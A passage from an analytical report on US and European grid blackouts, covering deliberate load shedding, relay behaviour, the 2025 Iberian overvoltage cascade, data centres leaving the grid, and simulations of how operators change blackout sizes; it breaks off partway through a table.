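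Winter Storm Elliott caused a more ordinary shortage on 23 and 24 December 2022. As generators failed and neighbours stopped sending power, several utilities in the southeastern United States each decided on cuts for their own area. According to Power Magazine, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) cut up to 3,000 megawatts of load over nearly eight hours. Duke Energy's two areas in the Carolinas cut up to 1,900 megawatts over a combined three hours. Two Kentucky utilities that operate together also cut load. When the Kentucky Public Service Commission (2023) opened an investigation, it noted that they had lost imports, access to a shared reserve and some of their own generation.

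The New Orleans cuts of 25 May 2025 were much smaller. MISO ordered cuts of about 600 megawatts, and nearly 100,000 residents lost power, according to The Center Square's *MISO addresses New Orleans outage, defends decision*. MISO set the amount, and the local utilities chose which customers to disconnect. The danger had built up over weeks. BIZ Magazine reported that a tornado had damaged a major line in March, planned work had taken about 2,600 megawatts of generation offline, and breakdowns had removed nearly 4,000 more. Then, on a hot holiday weekend, MISO's computer model showed a breach of a limit meant to prevent cascades.

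MISO gave only three minutes' warning before the final step, according to *Power Restored in New Orleans After Massive Outage Affects Over 100,000*, an aggregator's summary on Particle.news. Entergy admits in *A message to customers in South Louisiana* that it didn't carry out the order satisfactorily. MISO called the cut a last resort, but Skrmetta, a Louisiana regulator, asked why industrial customers who get discounts for accepting interruptions hadn't been interrupted first.

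In July 2026, PJM used contracts of this kind to avoid ordinary load shedding. Demand on its grid came close to a 20-year-old record on 2 July, and a sudden loss of generation forced it to call on standby plants. *Largest US power grid PJM orders emergency curbs as electricity use nears record peak* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that the evening of 2 July passed without outages and that PJM ordered paid reductions the next day. PJM also had approval to curtail data centres and other large users as a last resort, according to *PJM anticipates new peak demand record as heat wave tests power grid* (DiGangi, 2026).

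| Event | Who decided | What prompted the decision | Size of the cut | Automatic backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, February 2021 | ERCOT | Falling reserves, then falling frequency | 10,500 MW ordered in 40 minutes, 20,000 MW by evening | Low-frequency relays on at least a quarter of demand |
| Louisiana and eastern Texas, 16 February 2021 | MISO | A warning about the loss of one more line | 1,000 MW ordered in 21 minutes | Line protection; frequency was probably too steady for low-frequency relays |
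| Southeastern US, December 2022 | Each utility for its own area | Failed generators and lost imports | 5,400 MW in total | Low-frequency relays, if the whole eastern grid ran short |
| New Orleans, May 2025 | MISO | A limit in a computer model | About 600 MW | Line protection; low-frequency relays unlikely to act |
| PJM, July 2026 | PJM | High demand, lost generation, overloaded lines | Paid reductions only | Load shedding still in reserve |

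### How a rescue becomes an outage

From 15 to 18 February 2021, the federal log records a loss of 4,966 megawatts in Harris County, which includes Houston, affecting 1.39 million customers. The event type is listed as "Severe Weather", and only the reporting criterion column identifies it as deliberate load shedding. An analyst who removed weather events to isolate the operators' effect would delete part of the largest deliberate power cut in US history.

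The reported size of that cut also depends on who adds it up. The Harris County entry covers about a quarter of the Texas total, and another entry for deliberate cuts in the same log lists its size as unknown. An analyst who treated each entry as a separate blackout would count one very large event as several medium-sized ones. FERC and NERC's headline figure of 23,418 megawatts instead adds together the highest cuts in Texas, SPP and MISO, which occurred at different times and on two separate interconnections. For a single grid, the better figure is 20,000 megawatts. The headline figure also leaves out MISO's cuts for overloaded lines.

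By either total, the rescue is among the largest events on record. FERC and NERC rank it third by megawatts, behind the blackouts of August 2003 and August 1996. The collapse it may have prevented would have been about as large as the 2003 blackout. If the grid would otherwise have collapsed, the operators replaced an event at the far end of the size distribution with a slightly smaller one.

To see how cutting load changes the tail, suppose operators on the invented grid from the statistical model replace five of its 10 failures above 10,000 megawatts with deliberate cuts of 2,000 megawatts each. They can't tell exactly which failures would have spread, so suppose they also make 15 unnecessary cuts of the same size.

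| | Above 1,000 MW | Above 10,000 MW | Exponent between these sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No operators | 100 | 10 | 1.00 |
| Five collapses replaced by cuts | 100 | 5 | 1.30 |
| The same, plus 15 unnecessary cuts | 115 | 5 | 1.36 |
| All deliberate cuts deleted from the record | 95 | 5 | 1.28 |

Operators make very large blackouts less likely here, but they increase the total number of blackouts. Deleting the deliberate load cuts from the record doesn't recover the original line, because the five prevented collapses would then be missing. The analyst would have to replace the cuts that prevented those collapses with blackouts of the size they would have reached, and delete only the unnecessary cuts.

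The size of a load cut is a poor guide to the size of the collapse it prevented. According to NERC, 61,305 megawatts of generation were unavailable in February 2021, and operators cut 23,418 megawatts of load. During Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022, 90,500 megawatts were unavailable, but utilities cut only 5,400. In January 2025, 71,022 megawatts were unavailable, and operators cut nothing. Texas had to cut so much in 2021 partly because it could import so little power. The eastern grid is far larger, so its smaller cuts in 2022 may have prevented a larger collapse.

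Paid reductions like PJM's make near misses even harder to find in the statistics, because analysts such as Hines and colleagues don't count voluntary reductions as blackouts. If grid operators rely more on contracts with data centres and less on cutting off neighbourhoods, the record will show fewer blackouts even if the grid comes just as close to collapse.

### Whether relays would have saved the grid anyway

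If automatic load shedding would have stopped the Texas collapse, the operators' contribution was smaller than it seems. FERC and NERC considered what might have happened if Texas had lost another large generator while its reserves were low. Frequency could have fallen sharply past 59.3 hertz, where the first group of relays disconnects 5 percent of demand. Disconnecting that demand might have stabilised the grid, or it might have caused voltage or frequency to overshoot and knocked out more generation. The agencies concluded that only a detailed simulation could show how far the blackout would have spread.

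Their figures allow a rough check of whether automatic shedding could have replaced the operators' cuts. Texas reserves at least 25 percent of demand for automatic shedding, which was about 16,000 megawatts at 01:20. Operators had ordered 10,500 megawatts of cuts by 02:00, so the relays would have had enough load available to replace those cuts if nobody had acted. They would not have had enough for the 20,000 megawatts of cuts the following evening.

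The generators' timers complicate this because they run between 59.3 and 59.4 hertz, where the relays that shed load aren't supposed to act. Frequency stayed in that band for the entire four minutes and 23 seconds. If it had stayed there for nine minutes, 17,000 megawatts of generation would have disconnected. The minimum reserve, a quarter of demand, was by then about 15,400 megawatts, so it wouldn't have covered the loss even if every relay had worked.

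A weak response by operators could therefore have been worse than none. Cuts just large enough to hold frequency above 59.3 hertz would have kept the relays from acting while the timers ran down. With no cuts, frequency would probably have dropped through the band within a minute or two and set off the relays. FERC and NERC left it to a simulation to determine whether the relays would have saved the grid.

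Operators also used up some of the automatic backup. As the cuts grew during 15 February, utilities ran short of other customers to disconnect and had to cut off some of the circuits reserved for the relays. The relays could not have shed that load if frequency had plunged again. Because manual and automatic load shedding drew on some of the same customers, an estimate that adds their effects as if they were independent would count some of the protection twice.

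Low-frequency relays respond to a shortage across the whole interconnection, so they offer much less protection against an overloaded line. On the morning of 15 February 2021, frequency on the eastern grid stayed within its normal range while both MISO and SPP were in an emergency. A few hundred megawatts too many on the lines into New Orleans barely changes the grid's frequency. Line protection would eventually have disconnected the overloaded equipment, but that can start a cascade as well as stop one. MISO says only that without the cut, cascading outages "may have resulted". If a cascade would have followed, the operators' order was probably the last safeguard before the lines began to disconnect, although the cut was only about a hundredth the size of the 2003 blackout.

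## Separate automatic protection from human action

Once lines and generators start to disconnect, the outcome depends mostly on devices that act without human approval. The same kind of device can limit a failure in one case and spread it in another. Utilities relied on these devices long before NERC began its outage list, so part of the record already reflects automatic control.

### How the devices work

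A distance relay protects a transmission line against short circuits. It divides the voltage at its end of the line by the current to get the impedance, a measure of how strongly the circuit ahead opposes the current. A short circuit draws a large current at a low voltage, so the impedance drops, and it drops further the closer the fault is. The relay can therefore estimate the distance to the fault from these two local measurements.

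Engineers divide that distance into zones. Zone 1 covers most of the line, and the relay responds to a fault there at once. Zone 2 extends slightly past the far end of the line. Zone 3 extends beyond the next line, as a backup in case that line's relays fail. The relay waits a second or more before responding to a fault in zone 3, so that those relays can act first.

In July 2026 a conductor came loose on a line in northern Virginia. The fault was in zone 1 of the near-end relay and zone 2 of the far-end relay. The relays cleared it in two to three cycles (33 to 50 milliseconds), according to slides from the local utility, Dominion, presented with Wharton (2026), in *Dominion Load Transfer Event*. The far-end relay evidently skipped the usual zone 2 delay, which is possible when the two ends exchange signals.

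Load-shedding relays disconnect a fixed share of customers at each stage, so a deeper fall in frequency leads to a larger cut. Voltage, unlike frequency, is local, so undervoltage relays can respond to a shortage in one city that barely changes the frequency. They wait several seconds because a short circuit also lowers the voltage until a line relay clears it.

| Device | Typical setting | Typical time to act |
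|---|---|---|
| Distance relay, zone 1 | Faults on the first 80 to 90 percent of the line | Under 0.1 seconds |
| Distance relay, zone 2 | Faults up to slightly past the far end | 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, or less if the two ends communicate |
| Distance relay, zone 3 | Faults beyond the next line | 1 to 2 seconds |
| Underfrequency load shedding | First stage at 59.3 hertz in Texas and 49 hertz in continental Europe | A fraction of a second |
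| Undervoltage load shedding | Voltage below about 90 percent of normal | Several seconds |
| Remedial action scheme | Different for each grid | Often under a second |

A remedial action scheme is a pre-programmed response to a named failure, and it often combines measurements from several places. For example, if a line out of a region with many power plants fails, the scheme may shut down some of the plants before the remaining lines overload. Imai and colleagues distinguish schemes that respond to a listed event from schemes that respond to the grid's behaviour. Event-based schemes are fast, but engineers must anticipate the event. Schemes based on the grid's behaviour can handle unforeseen causes, but they act only after voltage, frequency or power flow changes. Each scheme also makes the grid more complicated, and operators can struggle to track which ones are active.

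### Load shedding as a brake

When the European grid split into three islands on 4 November 2006, only the western island needed large automatic cuts to load. The north-eastern island had too much generation, and the south-eastern one was close to balance. In the west, relays had to cut about twice the original shortage before frequency stabilised. More than half of that load shedding made up for generators that disconnected after the split, many because their own protection systems tripped them.

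A later split needed much smaller cuts. Imai and colleagues describe how overload protection at one substation set off a cascade that divided the European grid in two. In the western part, disconnecting 1,700 megawatts of load from customers with interruptible contracts stopped the fall in frequency at 49.74 hertz, well above the level at which ordinary load shedding starts. The eastern part had a surplus of power and lost 975 megawatts of generation. The two parts reconnected after about an hour.

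Both automatic and manual load shedding count towards the size of a blackout. In the western US blackout of 10 August 1996, underfrequency relays shed 28,000 megawatts, according to Papic and Vaiman. Later accounts put the whole loss at about 30,000 megawatts, so the relays' programmed response made up more than nine tenths of one of the largest blackouts on record. The blackout's size mainly reflects how much load the relays were set to cut, and we can't tell from it how much the grid would have lost without them.

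### Relays that spread a failure

A distance relay can mistake heavy load for a distant fault. If a line carries power $S$ at voltage $V$, the impedance that the relay measures is

$$|Z|=\frac{V^2}{S}.$$

If the power triples and the voltage falls by a tenth, the impedance drops to 27 percent of its earlier value. Zone 3 has the longest reach, so a falling impedance enters it first. Relays also compare the timing of voltage and current, which usually distinguishes load from a fault but becomes less reliable when voltage sags.

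In August 2003, at the start of the blackout's fast phase, a relay disconnected Ohio's Sammis–Star line because of its load. Chen, Thorp and Dobson (2005) point out in *Cascading dynamics and mitigation assessment in power system disturbances* that the northeastern blackout of 1965 also began this way. They add that several relays failed to act in the New York blackout of 1977 and that others acted wrongly in the western disturbances of 1996.

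NERC's studies found that relaying was involved in more than 70 percent of major disturbances over a long period. Chen and colleagues explain that the relays didn't necessarily start these disturbances but helped them spread. The figure is hard to interpret because relays do the disconnecting in almost every cascade, and it depends heavily on what NERC counted as involvement. Papic and Vaiman give a similar figure, but it also comes from NERC's reports, so it doesn't independently confirm the first. NERC's studies also leave out the faults that relays cleared before they could become major disturbances.

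A relay that spreads a blackout may still be working as designed. A burned-out transformer can take months to replace, so disconnecting equipment before it is damaged may widen the outage but shorten its duration.

### Hidden failures

Some relays have a defect that nobody can detect in normal operation and that makes them disconnect equipment by mistake only when something else goes wrong nearby. Engineers call this a hidden failure. It undermines the N-1 rule, because a grid that can survive the loss of any one line may lose two at once.

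In Chen and colleagues' simulation of the effect, losing a line exposes every line connected to either of its ends. An exposed line within its limit has a 1 percent chance of disconnecting wrongly. Above the limit, the chance rises steadily until disconnection is certain at 1.4 times the limit. With six exposed lines, all within their limits, the chance of losing at least one is about 6 percent. A single exposed line at 1.2 times its limit has about a 50 percent chance of disconnecting.

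They then varied the probability of hidden failures on a simplified model of the western US grid. With fewer hidden failures, the power-law tail became steeper but didn't disappear. Better relays would therefore make large blackouts rarer without limiting their maximum size. Operators have the same effect in the one-phase model, so an analyst who saw the tail become steeper over the years couldn't tell whether control rooms or relays had improved.

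### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

The blackout of 28 April 2025 was the first in Europe caused by excessive voltage. Voltage depends on reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that moves back and forth between the grid and equipment without doing useful work. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Lightly loaded lines supply reactive power, so voltage tends to rise when power flows fall.

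ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators that succeeded UCTE, published a 49-member panel's report in March 2026. According to *Anatomy of a Blackout*, POWER Magazine's detailed summary of the report, Spanish and French operators spent part of the half hour before the blackout calming oscillations in power flows. They did this by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, which also reduced the load on the lines and so raised the voltage.

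The voltage had also dipped during the oscillations, so operators had disconnected some shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power. At 12:32 only about 58 percent of Spain's reactor capacity was in use, according to the slides in ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026).

| Time | Seconds from first large disconnection | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | −57 | Voltage starts to rise at many points |
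| 12:32:57 | 0 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, and 355 MW of generation with it |
| 12:33:16 | 19 | 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | 20–21 | Another 928 MW disconnects in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | 22 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and automatic load shedding is under way |
| 12:33:21 | 24 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
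| 12:33:24 | 27 | The last link to France, a direct-current line, disconnects |

The voltage rise began as large wind and solar plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts. Spanish rules required them to absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, regardless of voltage. When they produced less, they absorbed less, and the voltage went up. Some rooftop solar systems then disconnected because of the high voltage. Each later loss removed more equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, which pushed the voltage higher and led more generators to disconnect.

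The generators had little margin for high voltage. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts, while plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440, depending on their age. Some plants' protection acted below those limits, and some acted without a delay that would have let a brief spike pass. Many renewable plants also connect through collector substations that belong to other companies. EPRI, a US power research institute, notes that overvoltage protection disconnected such substations during the cascade, so plants could lose their connection even if their own relays hadn't acted.

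As generation disappeared, frequency fell to 48 hertz, according to Carbon Brief's *What we do and do not know about the blackout*. Relays disconnected pumps and then customers, and the panel found that they worked as designed. But engineers had designed them for a shortage of power, and cutting off customers reduces the load on lines, which raises the voltage. A Spanish government report said the disconnections may have added to the overvoltage in this way, according to Modern Power Systems. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, also said its defence systems could not isolate such an incident. It had an interest in saying so, but the panel, led by experts from Austria and Hungary, reached much the same conclusion.

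This was a fast event under the sorting rule for past blackouts if we measure the 19 seconds from Granada to Badajoz. If we start when the voltage began to rise, operators had 76 seconds and the event is borderline. Either way, they didn't have time to connect the remaining reactors, which they had to switch manually. The panel recommends automatic switching. Its simulations indicate that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade, so automating this task might have kept the blackout from happening.

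European incident records contain little evidence of what caused the blackout of 28 April 2025 in Spain and Portugal. Voltage in Spain stayed above 110 percent of normal for 16 seconds, but this counts as a voltage violation on the official incident scale only after 30 seconds. A section of the final report reprinted in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026) therefore lists no voltage violation for Spain. An analyst who searched the classifications for voltage problems would miss the most important one in this blackout.

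### Data centres that leave the grid together

Customers' equipment can also act at this speed. On the evening of 10 July 2024, a lightning-protection device failed on a 230-kilovolt line in Virginia. The relays correctly disconnected the line, and automatic switches at each end then tried three times to reconnect it in case the fault had cleared, but it had not. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* reports six faults in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds. During each fault, nearby voltage fell to between 25 and 40 percent of normal.

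Data centres have batteries or flywheels that supply power during such dips. Many were also set to switch to their backup supply after three dips within a minute and stay there until someone reconnected them manually. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid at that moment and did not return for hours. The total loss was about 1,500 megawatts.

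Each rule made sense on its own. Reconnecting a line automatically is useful because many faults are brief, and it is reasonable for a data centre to stop relying on a supply that keeps failing. The problem arose because the reconnection attempts came close enough together to reach the data centres' limit.

A similar interaction had already caused a blackout in South Australia in 2016. Storms caused several faults, and Imai and colleagues describe how wind farms' settings made them shut down after repeated voltage dips. The loss of 456 megawatts overloaded the lines to the neighbouring state, and all of South Australia lost power.

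Virginia lost demand instead of generation, so frequency and voltage rose. NERC found that neither reached a risky level, so the grid was in less danger than the Data Center Dynamics headline *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts* suggests. Operators still had to disconnect capacitors, which supply reactive power, to bring the voltage down. Planners had prepared for the sudden loss of large power plants, but not of this much demand.

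When data centres follow the same rule for leaving the grid, very large losses become more likely, even if the average loss stays the same. Suppose each of the 60 data centres in that headline uses 25 megawatts and has a 10 percent chance of leaving during a disturbance. If they leave independently, the average loss is 150 megawatts, and the chance of losing half of them or more is below one in a trillion. If they all follow the same rule and leave together, the average is still 150 megawatts, but one disturbance in ten removes all 1,500. This is a common-mode failure, in which many components fail together because they share a cause, such as the same software. The real data centres had different equipment and fell between these extremes.

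Another 1,500 megawatts left the grid in the same area in February 2025, according to PJM. NERC's *Incident Review Posted* (2026) announces a separate study of cryptocurrency mines that reduce their load during faults. The largest event on PJM's grid came on 22 July 2026, after the fault on the Virginia line with the loose conductor. Demand in Dominion's area fell 22 percent within about a minute, from 17,448 to 13,579 megawatts.

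The load disconnected from the grid in two waves, 2,970 megawatts first and 1,099 megawatts 67 seconds later. Wharton, an engineer at PJM, attributes the second wave to high voltage caused by the first. If so, this was a small cascade like the Iberian one, with data centres disconnecting instead of generators. However, Dominion's preliminary timeline shows two more failed attempts to reconnect the line in the 15 seconds before the second wave, so further voltage dips could also explain it. Automatic switches and operators brought the voltage down, and the data centres returned to the grid within 30 minutes.

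Outage records may omit such events because the data centres kept running on their own power. Analysts who exclude voluntary reductions, as Hines and colleagues did, would have grounds to exclude these events too.

Regulators are now writing rules for ride-through (staying connected during a brief disturbance). On 16 July 2026, six days before the largest event, FERC ordered NERC to file mandatory standards for data centres and similar loads (Patel, 2026, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*). The standards passed their final ballot in October and cover sites of 50 megawatts or more on high-voltage connections (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC and PJM each submitted proposals in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

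NERC's first standards cover connection requirements and data for computer models. As of August, it expected to add minimum ride-through requirements in 2027. PJM (2026) wants its own ride-through requirements to start on 16 January 2027, with a year for existing sites to comply. It argues that they would have reduced the effects of the July event, though it is defending its own proposal. PJM already serves about 10,000 megawatts of such load and expects up to 30,000 more by 2030. In Texas, the first sites built to the state's ride-through standard were about to open in November 2026, according to *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability* (Cooper, 2026), an opinion piece by the head of a supplier.

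### Machine decisions in the record

These failures spread within seconds, too fast for anyone in a control room to limit them. In the two-phase model, operators don't affect the exponent above the threshold, $h'/g'$, so replacing them with software wouldn't change it as long as the automatic protection stayed the same.

The records of the fast phase are therefore better evidence about an automated grid than someone worried about human operators might expect, because they show how large blackouts become when machines respond at full speed. Dobson, Maldonado and Anitescu came closest to isolating this phase by studying lines that failed within the same minute, and they found a heavy tail.

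However, that evidence can become outdated even if operators stay. Rooftop solar systems and large data centres were rare or absent during most of the years in NERC's list, and both now disconnect in large numbers within seconds. They could change $h'$ and $g'$ in ways that can't be estimated from older blackouts. A forecaster who corrected the record only for the loss of operators would miss any such change.

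### Fixed rules and systems that choose

A relay compares one or a few measurements at its own location with limits that an engineer chose, then carries out a preset action. Anyone with a complete list of settings can work out in advance how a healthy relay should respond to a given fault. In Virginia, an engineer who had both the timing of the reconnection attempts and the data centres' limit of three dips could have predicted the result, but apparently nobody had considered them together.

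A remedial action scheme uses more information, but its designers still specify each response. Designers of a system that chooses its own actions, such as a controller trained on simulated grids, instead give it a goal and a range of possible actions. The system then selects an action for each situation, including those the designers never considered. Such a system might have recognised that the dips in Virginia were harmless and kept the data centres connected, but it might also have disconnected them for a reason that engineers could not find in a list of settings. Engineers would have to test it on many simulated faults, and could still miss the combination that mattered.

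A central controller could also disconnect many lines with one wrong decision. A defective relay usually disconnects only one, and its error spreads widely only if many devices share the defect or other equipment reacts. We therefore can't tell from the long history of relays how a system that chooses its own actions would behave, particularly in the slow phase, where it would make decisions that operators now make.

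## Estimate the operator's effect by simulation

Researchers can simulate the same grid failure with and without operators, a comparison no blackout record contains. The result depends on how they model the operators and how long a period they simulate. In simulations of a single failure, operators make it much smaller, but a simulation that follows a grid for decades suggests that capable operators can also make large blackouts more common.

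### One failure, three responses

Anghel and colleagues simulated a grid with 133 lines, 24 generators, about 2,000 megawatts of local demand and 100 nodes, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. They removed four high-voltage lines at once, cutting the main routes from the large generators in the north to customers in the southeast. Four other lines became overloaded, two at about 120 percent of their rating and two at 108 percent.

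If the utility does nothing, the two most heavily loaded lines disconnect after 3.6 hours. Their power shifts to other lines, overloading them by 70 and 50 percent, and those lines disconnect at 3.8 and 4.2 hours. The last line into the southeast follows almost at once, and nearly half of all demand goes unserved until a crew repairs one of the original lines. The table compares this with two immediate responses.

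| Response | Load lost | Duration | Unserved energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 974 MW | 21.3 hours | 20,700 MWh |
| Shed load | 108 MW | 25 hours | 2,700 MWh |
| Shed load and adjust generators | 73 MW | 25 hours | 1,800 MWh |

The better response reduces the megawatts lost by a factor of 13 and the unserved energy by a factor of 11. The energy falls by less because the deliberate cuts start at once and last until the repair. Under NERC's thresholds, a deliberate cut of 108 megawatts would just qualify for the record and one of 73 megawatts probably wouldn't. The same four line failures could therefore be recorded as a large blackout, as a small one or not at all.

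The simulated operators had an easy task, though. At the invented stopping rate of 0.04 per minute, operators with 3.6 hours to respond would be too late less than once in 5,000 times. In Italy in 2003, a line could safely run at 110 percent of its capacity for only about 15 minutes. The simulation also holds demand constant, and Anghel and colleagues warn that the result could change if demand were rising or falling when the lines failed.

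### Operators who can miss an overload

The full model allows for worse responses. When a line becomes overloaded, the operator does one of three things, each with a probability that the researcher chooses:

- switch the line off before it overheats, which leaves it undamaged and ready to reconnect;
- miss the overload because of a wrong picture of the grid, so that the line heats up, fails and needs repair;
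- adjust generators and shed load until the overload is gone.

When a repaired line is ready, the operator must also choose whether to reconnect it right away, which may overload something else, or first adjust generators and shed more load. In the paper's sample run, some lines fail again soon after they return to service because the rest of the grid hasn't recovered.

Anghel and colleagues then tested how cautious an operator should be. A cautious operator keeps every line below 90 percent of its rating, while a risk-taking one tolerates some overload to avoid disconnecting customers.

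| When operators act | Average demand unserved over time | Average cost of an event |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 percent of the line's rating | 10.70 MW | 4,026 MWh |
| Above 100 percent | 0.35 MW | 178 MWh |
| At the highest overload tested | 7.27 MW | 2,966 MWh |

Losses were by far the smallest when the operator acted exactly at the rating. The cautious operator cut off customers whom the lines could have served, and the risk-taking operator let more cascades develop. Dividing one column by the other gives the number of events, which was one every 16 to 22 days at all the settings tested. The operator's policy changed the size of events by a factor of more than 20 but their frequency by only about a third.

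In this test the operator never misses an overload, because the researchers set the probability of the third response to 1. The model can represent a confused operator, but these results compare the policies of an attentive one. *Reliability Analysis of Electric Power Systems Using an Object-oriented Hybrid Modeling Approach*, the Swiss-grid study, instead models operators whose response time researchers can change to see how it affects reliability.

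### The western grid without operators

Spiewak, Buldyrev and colleagues left operators out of their simulation. *A study of cascading failures in real and synthetic power grid topologies* uses the layout of the western US grid, with 13,135 nodes and 17,544 lines. Each line can carry a fixed multiple of its initial load, called the tolerance, and lines that carry almost no load at first get a minimum capacity. They remove one heavily loaded line, recalculate the currents, remove every line that is now over its limit, and repeat until no more lines fail.

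The simulated blackouts were either small or very large. With a tolerance of 1.6, which lets most lines carry 60 percent more than their initial load, the grid typically still served either about 97 percent of demand or about 63 percent, and almost no runs ended between 75 and 90 percent. When the first line to fail was among the most heavily loaded, a tolerance below 1.3 always led to a large blackout (less than 80 percent of demand served). Large blackouts were very rare with a tolerance above 2.

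Small cascades ended within about eight rounds of failures. Large ones took more than 10 rounds, and up to about 40 on grids with high tolerance, meaning more spare capacity. The large cascades began with a latent period, during which the damage stayed close to the first failed line. The length of this period was proportional to the tolerance. Spiewak and colleagues conclude that operators could stop most large blackouts by stepping in during the latent period.

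They didn't simulate operators stepping in, and their rounds have no set length in real time. Operators might have hours to act during the latent period if each round represents a line slowly overheating, but only seconds if each represents a relay responding to an overload. Operators would also have trouble recognizing large cascades early, because the damage at first spreads slowly in both small and large ones. An operator who cut load every time would often disconnect customers to stop a cascade that was about to end by itself.

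The gap between this model and the real record isn't a reliable measure of the operators' contribution. Losing 37 percent of the roughly 150,000 megawatts that the western grid supplies would mean a blackout of about 56,000 megawatts, nearly twice the largest on record there, but the model lacks other defences besides operators. It has no relays that shed load when frequency falls, and it ignores the N-1 rule. The paper treats the loss of one line in the model as equivalent to the loss of two on a real grid that follows the rule, which happens much less often. Any of these differences could explain why the record contains no blackout that large.

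### How human error changes the tail

*Impacts of Operators' Behavior on Reliability of Power Grids during Cascading Failures* (Wang, Rahnamay-Naeini and colleagues, 2018) models operator error as part of the cascade. The model is a Markov chain, in which the chance of each next step depends only on the current state. The state includes the number of failed lines and the largest capacity among them. At each step, either the cascade stops or one more line fails. Wang and colleagues applied the model to a standard test grid with 118 nodes and 186 lines.

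They first ran ordinary power-flow simulations to estimate the chance that a cascade stops after a given number of failures, assuming that operators always respond correctly. Call this chance $P_{\text{stop}}$. They then reduced it to allow for error:

$$P_{\text{stop}}\times(1-b\,E),$$

where $E$ is the probability of human error and $b$ is a weight for how much an error matters at that stage. The error probabilities come from SPAR-H, a method that the US nuclear regulator published. It starts from a basic error rate of 1 percent for diagnosing a problem, or 0.1 percent for carrying out an action, and multiplies it by factors for conditions such as time pressure and stress. A bare minimum of time multiplies the rate by 10, for instance, and extreme stress multiplies it by 5.

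The table applies these factors to the rate for diagnosis.

| Lines failed | Time available | Stress | Chance of error | Stopping chance multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5, all small | More than enough | Normal | 0.1% | 0.99 |
| 6 to 10, or a medium-sized line | Enough | High | 2% | 0.95 |
| 11 to 50, or a large line | Bare minimum | Extreme | 50% | 0.25 |
| More than 50 | Too little | Not considered | Certain | 1.00 |

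On these figures, nearly all of the operators' effect on outage size comes from the middle of the cascade, because operators rarely make errors at the start and their errors no longer matter after 50 failures.

The main comparison assumes that lines may disconnect at 70 percent of their capacity and that operators can't shed 30 percent of the load. When demand is 75 percent of generating capacity and operators make no mistakes, the number of failed lines has a roughly exponential distribution. With human error, the distribution has a heavy tail. When demand is 90 percent of generating capacity, the tail is heavy even without human error.

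The paper's fitted formula for $P_{\text{stop}}$ helps explain both results. At 75 percent loading, a cascade that has passed about 10 failures has a 6 percent chance of stopping at each step, so about 8 percent of such cascades grow past 50 failures. If human error cuts the chance of stopping to a quarter of that, 55 percent grow past 50. At 90 percent loading, the formula gives a stopping chance of about zero in this range, so human error can hardly lower it further.

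The result is sensitive to the choice of basic error rate. If relieving an overload were classified as an action rather than a diagnosis, the 55 percent would fall to about 10 percent, barely higher than the figure without operator error.

Wang and colleagues also found that error did little harm when lines disconnected only above 90 percent of their capacity and operators could shed almost all of the load. The distribution then stayed roughly exponential at every loading they plotted. By contrast, FirstEnergy's operators in Ohio could disconnect few of their customers by remote control.

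The model's baseline is a perfect operator, so it doesn't measure the effect of having no operator. Its formula can't be extended to that case either. Wang and colleagues chose weights $b$ of 10, 2.5 and 1.5 for the stages up to 50 failures, so when error is certain ($E=1$), $1-bE$ is negative at every one of those stages. Setting the negative values to zero would mean that no cascade stopped before 50 failures, however much spare capacity the grid had. Human error in this formula reduces both $h_o$ and the physical stopping rate $h_p$, whereas removing operators in the growth-and-stopping model takes away only $h_o$.

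The comparison is more useful for estimating what a grid could gain from automation. Software that always responded correctly and in time would match the baseline better than any human operator. At 75 percent loading, replacing fallible operators with such software would make large blackouts much rarer, the opposite of what people worried about automation expect. Real software would also make errors, which the model doesn't estimate.

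*Correlating Grid-operators' Performance with Cascading Failures in Smart-Grids (2019)* refined the error probabilities by tying them to the condition of the grid and to operators' training and experience, using an experimental estimate of how those conditions vary. But it still assumes that the chance of error rises with the number of failed lines. The Ohio blackout doesn't fit that assumption well, because FirstEnergy's operators missed the first line failure entirely, just as they missed the next two.

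Operators of local distribution networks mainly affect how long an outage lasts. Bessani, Fanucchi and colleagues (2016), in *The Impact of Operators' Performance in the Reliability of Cyber-Physical Power Distribution Systems*, simulated a small network with 13 branches. When a branch fails, an operator isolates it and reconnects the healthy branches by another route. A slower operator made outages longer but not more frequent. The model almost guarantees this result, because the operator's delay adds to the time customers are without power but can't cause another failure.

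### What the grid does over decades

Unlike these models, which all keep the grid's capacity fixed, OPA, the simulation that reproduces the drift towards a critical loading, lets it change. OPA stands for Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the Power Systems Engineering Research Center and the University of Alaska. Carreras, Reynolds-Barredo and colleagues (2019) describe a recent version in *Validating the OPA cascading blackout model on a 19402 bus transmission network*.

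Each simulated day starts with the grid in balance. Lines fail at random, about one every nine days across the whole grid. After a failure, an optimisation routine adjusts generators and sheds as little load as possible. Each line that reached its limit in the process then fails with a fixed probability, and the routine runs again until no more lines fail. The blackout's size is the total load shed.

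The grid also changes slowly from day to day. Demand grows by about 2 percent a year. The model adds generating capacity when the spare margin falls too low, and after a blackout it raises the limits of the lines involved by 7 percent.

Carreras, Lynch and colleagues used OPA to test the effect of operators in *Blackout Mitigation Assessment in Power Transmission Systems* (2003). The simulated operators could resolve overloads on at most 10 lines. Blackouts with one to 10 line outages became 40 percent less frequent, but those with no line outages or more than 10 became 110 percent more frequent. The total frequency of blackouts fell by only 15 percent.

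Those three percentages also determine the original mix. For every 100 blackouts without the operators' help, the numbers must have been roughly these:

| Line outages in the blackout | Without the operators' help | With it |
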